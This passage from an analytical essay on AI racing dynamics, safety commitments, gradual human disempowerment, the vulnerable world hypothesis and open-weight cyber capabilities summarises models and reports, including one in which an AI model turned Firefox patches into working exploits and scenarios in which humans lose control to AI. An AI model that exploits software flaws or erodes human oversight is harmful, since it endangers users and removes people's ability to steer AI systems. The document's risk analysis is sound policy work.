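The second reason for carelessness is the advantage of finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

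A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, a team that abandons all precautions gains an advantage equal to the difference in skill between the best possible team and the worst.

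Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and both start with a safety level of 0.7. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.7 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.007. But a disaster also becomes one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain exceeds the loss, both teams have reason to keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal.

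The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has a one in four chance of building a successful AI. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had a one in two chance. Neither team can reach those odds by itself, because a team that chose complete safety against a rival with a safety level of 0.5 would have only a one in eight chance of winning.

In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up:

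s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. The runner-up could overtake it only by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of success. It has no reason to do this, because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, so the leader's 40% chance of success is worth just as much to it. With a smaller lead, the leader would have to take more risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it.

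The overall chance of disaster in the three situations is:

- 1 − μ/(en) if nobody knows any capability and μ is below en
- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if each team knows its own and μ is below en − e + 1
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if everyone knows all of them and μ is below e

When μ is above these limits, the first risk is zero and the other two have different formulas, which approach zero as μ grows. With μ = 1, the results are:

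| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five is seldom weak. More information usually raises the risk, since a team that knows it has a close rival has more reason to hurry.

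Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. This conflicts with the argument from concentrated power, which favours several independent developers. There may be no number of developers that is best against both unsafe competition and concentrated power, so people have to judge which danger is greater.

### What the result depends on

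The race to develop AI is dangerous partly because the winner may take everything. In the present market, a laboratory that comes second can still sell its model and may lead again a few months later. But many people in the laboratories fear that the first one to automate its own research could pull permanently ahead, which would make coming second much worse.

In this model, precautions also always slow development. Some real precautions do, such as a month of testing before release, but others improve the product, since customers don't want AI that ignores their instructions. The teams in the model also choose only once, know exactly how much risk they are taking, and face no courts, customers or regulators.

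Lowering enmity can greatly reduce the risk. When neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. A chief executive who expects a disaster to kill his own family should much prefer a rival's success to a disaster, unless he thinks the rival is certain to cause one anyway. The formula for teams that know only their own capability is also unreliable when enmity is low. It still gives two teams with no enmity a one in three chance of disaster, although both could choose complete safety and neither would gain by switching. The model is a good guide to what raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts.

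### When rivals slow down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the two reasons for haste. Gan models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much of their computing goes into research on stronger models, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in the model to match that speed. The results are therefore not evidence of how dangerous AI is, but they show how the two reasons for haste might combine.

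Competing laboratories take more risk because each ignores the danger to the others and each wants the prize for arriving first. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, averaging over the order in which he removes the two causes. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Liability that made every laboratory account for the whole danger would still leave them competing for the prize.

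Gan's most surprising result favours openness. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete. Foreign rivals can also read it, and it may help people who want to misuse AI. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that spreading knowledge always speeds up a race.

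In Gan's calculations, slowing down helps because people use the time to learn about safety. If they learned nothing, a slower laboratory would only spend longer with a dangerous system. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to explain what people would do with the extra time.

Fudenberg and Koh show that two profit-seeking firms may slow down without a regulator. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's abilities are ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a firm that pauses can expect its rival to hold back too in order to protect its own profits.

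This is a serious objection to the idea that competition must end in a race, but the firms would still tolerate a high risk of disaster. In the simplest version, racing together is more profitable for them than slowing together unless the yearly rate of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If racing adds ten percentage points to their growth, they would accept a disaster risk of nearly 10% a year, even though their lost profits would be tiny compared with everyone else's losses.

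The two models also differ on the effect of information about rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, knowing a rival's abilities usually increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, so a firm can respond when a rival speeds up. Hidden progress then makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when firms would stop only if their rivals stopped, poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up. Real laboratories make decisions continually, so the later models seem more realistic, and they give a reason to want more disclosure about unreleased AI systems.

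In the experimental game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. This fits the idea that safety depends on how close a rival is and how it behaves, although playing a game is very different from running a company.

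### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do. It promised to pause if a model reached a certain level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if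 competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer rule out danger, but a model's passing them did not prove it was dangerous. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company could not meet the highest security standard alone, since the research institute RAND considered it "currently not possible" to stop the most capable state hackers.

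Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change mainly corrected design flaws, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one might have meant pausing for years. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He also thinks that if one company slowed down before it could show the danger clearly, people would probably think it was raising a false alarm.

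Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the earlier promise was also conditional. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent safeguards. They had already doubted that the company would pause. They also stress that version 3.0 did not weaken any safeguard then in place. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

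The episode is good evidence that a leading laboratory expects competition to limit what it can do alone, and that it changed a promise partly for that reason, but not that competition had already made its models less safe. A company that wants more freedom also has a reason to blame its rivals, although Karnofsky's account emphasises the competitive motive less than the official account does.

The new policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it can make a strong case for the model's safety. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them. The first promise resembles the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, in which a larger lead allows the leader to be safer. Its condition will seldom be met while the leading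 laboratories are only months apart.

Rivals can also copy one another's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed it. They worry that the same companies may now copy the retreat. Companies also sometimes pause on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own training. But OpenAI was responding to a breach that had already happened, and it is much harder for a company to pause because something might go wrong.

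### Governments race too

A national authority could stop the companies under it from racing one another, but it would not stop other countries from racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. A race between states would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for them to cooperate on safety research and for the public to debate their actions.

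The table above shows that merging laboratories might change the chance of disaster very little. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 give way to two national projects with an enmity of 1, because governments fear each other more than companies do. If every team knows every other team's capability, the chance of disaster stays at 67%. If nobody knows, it falls from 60% to 50%. Merging laboratories makes a race safer only if the new competitors are not much more hostile than the old ones.

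A government has some advantages over a company. It can run at a loss, it has to answer to some of the people an accident would hurt, and it can negotiate with other governments. But central control within one country does not remove the incentive to race, and people who propose it to stop the race need to explain how they would deal with foreign competition.

### How people could lose control gradually

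Competition could also weaken human control without any accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that nobody has to intend, unlike the coups in the Forethought report, which someone has to plot. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without human work. AI could remove the need for that work, and people might then lose much of their ability to steer the institutions.

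If two insurance companies use AI to assess claims and only one has an employee check each decision, the other pays claims in minutes and charges less. The first company loses customers until it drops the checks or closes, even though nobody at either company wanted less human control and the customers only wanted cheaper insurance. Companies then make the same choice about hiring, suppliers and investment. Once they expect machines to take over a job, they stop training young people to do it, so they may be unable to go back to using people later. Governments add to the pressure when they tax and regulate human work more heavily than AI.

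Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less say over what the economy produces. In the milder version, people are richer than today but decide very little. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and some people cannot afford necessities.

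States would face similar pressures. A government that handed more of its defence and administration to AI might gain an advantage over one that kept people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI income to oil states, whose rulers can often ignore the public because they don't need its taxes. Culture might drift in the same way, as people got more of their news, entertainment and companionship from machines.

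This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not prevent it. Institutions may also fail to correct one another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from economic harm but makes them depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

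The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people will lose power if their work is no longer needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive a large share of public spending because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But pensioners live among working people who expect to retire, and Norway's government still depends on officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

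*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. If millions of people lost their incomes, unrest or a political reaction might slow AI development before those people also lost their influence. This is plausible, but the interruption could come too late or be very unpleasant itself.

### Could competing AIs, or human choices, keep people in charge?

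Naam suggests that developers use their models to check one another's models. This would help against a single misbehaving system, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment. In the insurance example, an independent AI auditor would find that every claim had been assessed correctly, but the company would still have removed its human reviewers.

A defender of decentralised AI might reply that the right design would give people more influence. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, argues for AI that runs on networks of ordinary computers with no central owner. He has spent decades building such systems, so he has a stake in the answer, but he thinks decentralisation rules out some dangers and permits others. If his approach succeeded, a few companies would no longer control the machines that everyone relied on. But verifying that anyone had slowed down would be much harder,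 because there would be no large data centres to inspect. A network without an owner could also still reward the users who delegated most to it.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, disputes that market forces must push people to give up control. In his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*, he argues that an economy is ultimately about what people value. For example, people value gold largely because other people do. AI will change what people value in ways that are hard to predict, and even concepts like productivity and GDP may stop making sense. He accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, and worries that power may by default end up with a few organisations or with AI itself. But he thinks people, institutions and legislators can choose to accept less efficiency to keep their autonomy.

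He also rejects the opposite remedy of putting AI under the control of a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or a benevolent AI. He recalls that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify taking away freedoms, and that people later decided the result was not worth the loss of freedom. He prefers checks and balances, with no monopoly on intelligence.

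Barak's point about value is strongest where customers care who does the work. People still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten them for decades, and many will want a human priest or judge. The point is weaker for the insurance company, whose customers may not care who checks a claim, and weaker still for an army that fears defeat. A preference for human control has little effect on a market unless enough people will pay for it.

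His appeal to legislators is more convincing. If the law requires a person to review every rejected claim, no insurer loses customers by employing reviewers, because its competitors have to employ them too. People would then keep control through a rule that binds all the competitors, rather than through the market alone, and nobody would have to run the companies or choose their products. But the rule has to require real review, since an employee who approves a thousand AI decisions an hour isn't controlling anything. It also protects domestic insurers only if foreign ones must obey it when they sell to the same customers.

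## Irreversible harm and the case for limiting access

The case for limiting access to AI is about mistakes that people can't undo. Nobody can take back a model's weights once strangers have copied them, or bring back the victims of an epidemic that a model helped someone start. Other mistakes are expensive but reversible. Legislators can repeal a law that makes insurers keep human reviewers, and an insurer that dismissed its reviewers can usually hire new ones.

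Competition corrects an error only if people survive it and can trace it to its cause. When a popular model gives bad tax advice, customers know which company to complain to. If a man downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to plan an attack on a water company, investigators may never find out which model he used. In that case, neither the model's developer nor its competitors learn anything from the attack.

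### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

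His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if governments had closed every physics department, somebody would eventually have worked it out. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed cities.

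Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, or solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

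He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do devastating harm | Nuclear rivals who can each win by striking first |
| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage because it pays them | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
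| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful people miss | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

An AI model that enabled a novice to start a pandemic would be type 1. Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a possible case of type 2a, since a developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose its lead to someone more reckless. The insurers who drop their human reviewers one after another resemble type 2b. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, is a near precedent for type 0. Scientists expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

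Limiting access is mainly a remedy for type 1. It does much less about type 2a, where the danger comes from the few who still have access, or about type 0, where an accident can happen in a single well-guarded laboratory. Someone who fears a reckless race or a hidden flaw therefore needs another argument for central control.

### Preventive policing and world government

Bostrom does not think the world could stop inventing things, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He also thinks improving people's motives would not help much, because a single person could be enough to cause mass destruction with the worst technologies. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. The two remaining remedies are policing that could intercept almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global authority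 that could make states cooperate when their vital interests were at stake.

He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI examines the recordings and refers anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

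Bostrom describes this as what one danger might require, but he does not recommend it all things considered. He warns that despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and that people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics exaggerate Bostrom's position, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. That is fair to the passage the reader has in mind, but the critics' claim also has a basis in Bostrom's writing. He says that a general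 ability to deal with black balls of type 1 would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

The paper deliberately leaves it to other authors to examine the harm done by the remedy. Anyone who wants to act on the paper has to consider that harm, because a tyranny with perfect surveillance might also be impossible to undo. Someone who worries about irreversible harm therefore has to compare two hypothetical cases of it.

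Its narrower proposals are easier to accept. Laboratories could check the background of staff who work with dangerous pathogens. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that the machines that make it need not be sold to anyone who wants one. Closed AI models already work in much the same way, because a company that provides a model through an API can see what customers ask for and refuse some of it. If the company publishes the weights, it loses that control, as a manufacturer does when it sells a DNA machine.

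### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous releases can happen even if every developer is well-meaning and careful. Suppose ten developers each have a model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With thirty developers, the probability is about 79%. The developers who judged correctly make no difference, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) and compared it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm".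 Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The figures of 40% and 79% assume that the developers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely, since developers use many of the same safety tests. At the extreme, they all rely on one test and all make the same mistake. There is then effectively one decision, and the risk stays at 5% however many developers there are. For a case in between, suppose that one time in ten a shared test misses the danger, and each developer then has a 32% chance of misjudging the model. The rest of the time, each has a 2% chance. Each developer is still wrong 5% of the time overall, but the risk of a release is lower than with independent mistakes:

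| Developers | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 51% | 5% |

If the developers vote, however, shared mistakes increase the risk. Suppose at least six of the ten must approve a release. With independent mistakes, the dangerous model gets through about three times in a million. With partly shared mistakes, the risk is about 0.6%, and with identical mistakes, the vote doesn't help and the risk is 5% again. An agreement to seek second opinions is therefore much more useful if those opinions come from people who use different tests.

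Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to a law or a vote, or adjust for the fact that an unusually optimistic judgement is probably mistaken. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They resumed it under guidelines from a conference at Asilomar the following February. The scientists coordinated this without putting one laboratory in charge of the rest.

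It is harder to correct for the curse without any agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes a case in which each person sees a green or red light that is right 75% of the time. If ten developers release whenever their light is green, a harmful model gets out 94% of the time. If good and harmful models are equally common and equally important, the best policy is for each developer to act on only about 22% of its green lights. A good model then gets released 83% of the time, and a harmful one 43%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly think the curse applies even to rational agents. This is mathematically right, but it's hard to imagine a company ignoring most of its encouraging test results and trusting its competitors to do the same.

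Vetoes produce the same problem in reverse. If ten authorities can each block a release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a useful model dangerous, they will block a useful model 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can stop a resolution. So the curse is not a general argument for requiring more permissions.

The 2016 paper concedes that if people had always followed the principle of conformity, the world might well be worse off, because dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now count as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues had suggested in 2013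 that this good record might be luck, because the many separate gambles on science could amount to one large bet on the benefits of knowledge. They also worried that conformity helps groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses that would collapse if each acted on his own judgement. Leading AI laboratories that deferred to one another about what to release might resemble a cartel too.

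The historical record is good evidence against applying the principle to every new model. It's weaker evidence about a model that could help someone kill millions of people, because most admired mavericks could not have done that much damage if they had been wrong.

### Why access can make people safer

People who defend against attacks need AI too, and nobody has a complete list of them. For example, a volunteer may maintain a small piece of free software that thousands of hospitals rely on without knowing it. An official listing trusted users would probably include the large banks and miss the volunteer. This is Hayek's knowledge problem again, and one reason Naam prefers plural AI.

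Keeping a dangerous model in one place also means that a single theft or corrupt employee can defeat the arrangement. If a thief gets a model that few outsiders have used, the thief's targets will have had no practice defending against it. Secrecy also makes policy hard to challenge. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together and published an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, its staff believed that secrecy let a security elite decide nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending this mattered more than the help the article would give countries that wanted the bomb.

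Enforcing a ban on models that people have already downloaded can be worse than keeping models secret. A government can inspect a data centre fairly easily, but a downloaded model fits on a disk in somebody's house. To enforce a strict ban, police would have to search private computers and probably watch what people did with them, which leads towards the surveillance that opponents of limiting access fear.

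The claim that access to AI models helps people defend themselves is much stronger for software than for biology. A programmer can use a strong hacking model to find and repair flaws in her own software, but instructions for making a virus do little to help a citizen protect himself, because he has no way to develop and test a vaccine.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to combine wide access with a serious concern about catastrophe. The scientist Michael Nielsen discussed his proposal and quoted it at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). Buterin calls it "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Like Andreessen, he believes technology has enormous benefits, and he is uneasy about slowing it down. But he thinks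 the pursuit of profit will not lead to the right technologies by itself, so people have to favour those that make defence easier than attack.

Buterin argues that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without relying on a powerful central authority, and freer forms of government can thrive. His example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with but hard to invade. Bostrom recommends a similar policy, which he calls differential technological development. His examples include monitoring disease outbreaks and improving air filters. Both could support better air filters, though they disagree about surveillance and world government.

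Although Buterin supports decentralisation, he does not think that dispersing AI is enough. He doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in balance, because markets often produce natural monopolies and the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead. In one round of an experimental scheme for funding public goods in the Ethereum community, participants could pay a dollar to reduce what a project received. Many hated this, and Buterin concluded that decentralised groups find it very hard to deal with harmful activities. Even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

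Buterin also ran nine polls asking his Twitter followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or give one organisation a ten-year monopoly. The organisations included companies, governments and international bodies, and the majority chose delay in every poll. Nielsen points out that people who follow the co-founder of a decentralised currency were likely to dislike monopolies anyway.

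Nielsen admires Buterin's proposal but finds gaps in it. It is often hard to say which technologies are defensive. Nuclear states call their bombs defensive, and a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine. It is also unclear who would pay for safety, since it benefits people who have not bought it. The makers of the COVID-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin does not explain how to change the market to make defence profitable. Without that change, or public money, defensive acceleration depends on developers' goodwill, which a constrained thinker would not rely on.

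The most serious gap concerns what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage. He finds d/acc very sensible if there are no such recipes to discover, but if there are some, he considers it a good start that leaves the main problem unsolved. Nielsen (2024) adds in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a discovery may be ruinous in one world and harmless in another. A virus cannot devastate a population that is already immune, so it matters whether the vaccine comes first. But some recipes might defeat any defence, and society could then protect itself only by never finding them.

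Nielsen expects science to find such recipes eventually, and AI to make this happen sooner. He admits that this is an intuition and that people's training affects it, with physicists expecting more hidden dangers in nature than economists do. Better evidence is hard to get because the most convincing way to prove that a recipe exists would be to publish it. The lack of a published recipe is therefore poor evidence of safety, but the same problem lets any official justify a restriction by saying that the reasons are too dangerous to reveal.

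### Resilience or non-proliferation

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, but they reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They would rather prepare society to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever has the AI, than keep powerful AI in a few hands. They call the first approach resilience and the second non-proliferation.

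Fraudulent email shows the appeal of defences outside the model. A request for a friendly note to a company's accountant can look the same to a model whether it comes from a colleague or a thief. A filter at the company can check where the message came from, and a rule that two people must approve large payments limits the loss if the filter fails. Both work no matter which model or person wrote the note.

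Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation. They want a wide range of defences, not only alignment, and write that resilience is the most neglected and "must become central". They also expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself.

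That last claim makes some dangers less urgent, because an AI system can't run an economy until companies and officials have reorganised themselves around it. But defenders also work in organisations. A hospital may need months to approve a software update, while a criminal gang can start using a new model the afternoon it is released. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations adapt slowly, resilience may arrive late. They might reply that this is why the work should start now. They would be right, but a hospital could still be attacked before it installs the update.

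### How much a head start is worth

A policy can limit access temporarily, so that defenders get a dangerous ability before attackers do. A simple calculation shows when this helps. Suppose a new model can find flaws that defenders would need *D* months to repair if they all had access to it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit unrepaired flaws for *D* months. Now suppose only approved defenders have it for the first *L* months, and they repair flaws at a fraction *a* of the speed of all defenders together. Attackers also have a chance *r* of secretly getting the model at the start.

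If the restriction holds, defenders finish *aL* months' worth of repairs before the attackers arrive, so the dangerous period shrinks to *D* − *aL*. If it fails, attackers have the model throughout while most defenders lack it, and the dangerous period grows to *D* + (1 − *a*)*L*. The average is

D − (a − r)L.

The restriction therefore helps only if *a* is greater than *r*. With invented figures and a head start of six months, the results are:

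| Situation | Time needed for repairs | Repair speed *a* | Chance of a leak *r* | Average dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets access at once | 9 months | – | – | 9 months |
| Most important defenders approved | 9 months | 80% | 10% | 4.8 months |
| Few defenders approved | 9 months | 20% | 10% | 8.4 months |
| Few approved, and a leak is likely | 9 months | 20% | 50% | 10.8 months |
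| Most approved, but repairs are slow | 60 months | 80% | 10% | 55.8 months |

The formula measures only how many months the danger lasts, not how bad an attack would be or what people lose by not having the model for other purposes. But it suggests that supporters and opponents of restriction could both be right about different cases. Giving most of the important defenders a head start can nearly halve the dangerous period, while a leaky programme for a few of them can lengthen it.

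### Hacking

Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag in hacking is a rough measure of *L*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, Barry reported that the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Raschka found a shorter lag of about three months on general tests in December. If closed laboratories give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, those defenders may have roughly half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. The estimate came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap may have narrowed since.

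Half a year is useful only if defenders can finish repairs in that time. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Anyone can read such a fix and try to work out which flaw it repairs. The model turned fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once. This is strong evidence that writing a repair is not enough, because a published repair can show attackers where to look until users install it. It also suggests that sending out fixes sooner would help without restricting anyone, though this is easier for a browser maker than for a manufacturer of hospital scanners.

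In late October so many people disclosed critical flaws in widely used software that the month became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that emergency responders were under strain, which he takes as a sign of "the system working". He has a point, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and more disclosures don't necessarily mean more damage. But he also expects disclosures to keep rising for a long time, and exhausted responders make more mistakes.

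Moonshot tried an approach between publishing everything and withholding the weights with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the model's failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. General programming skill seems to provide most of what hacking requires.

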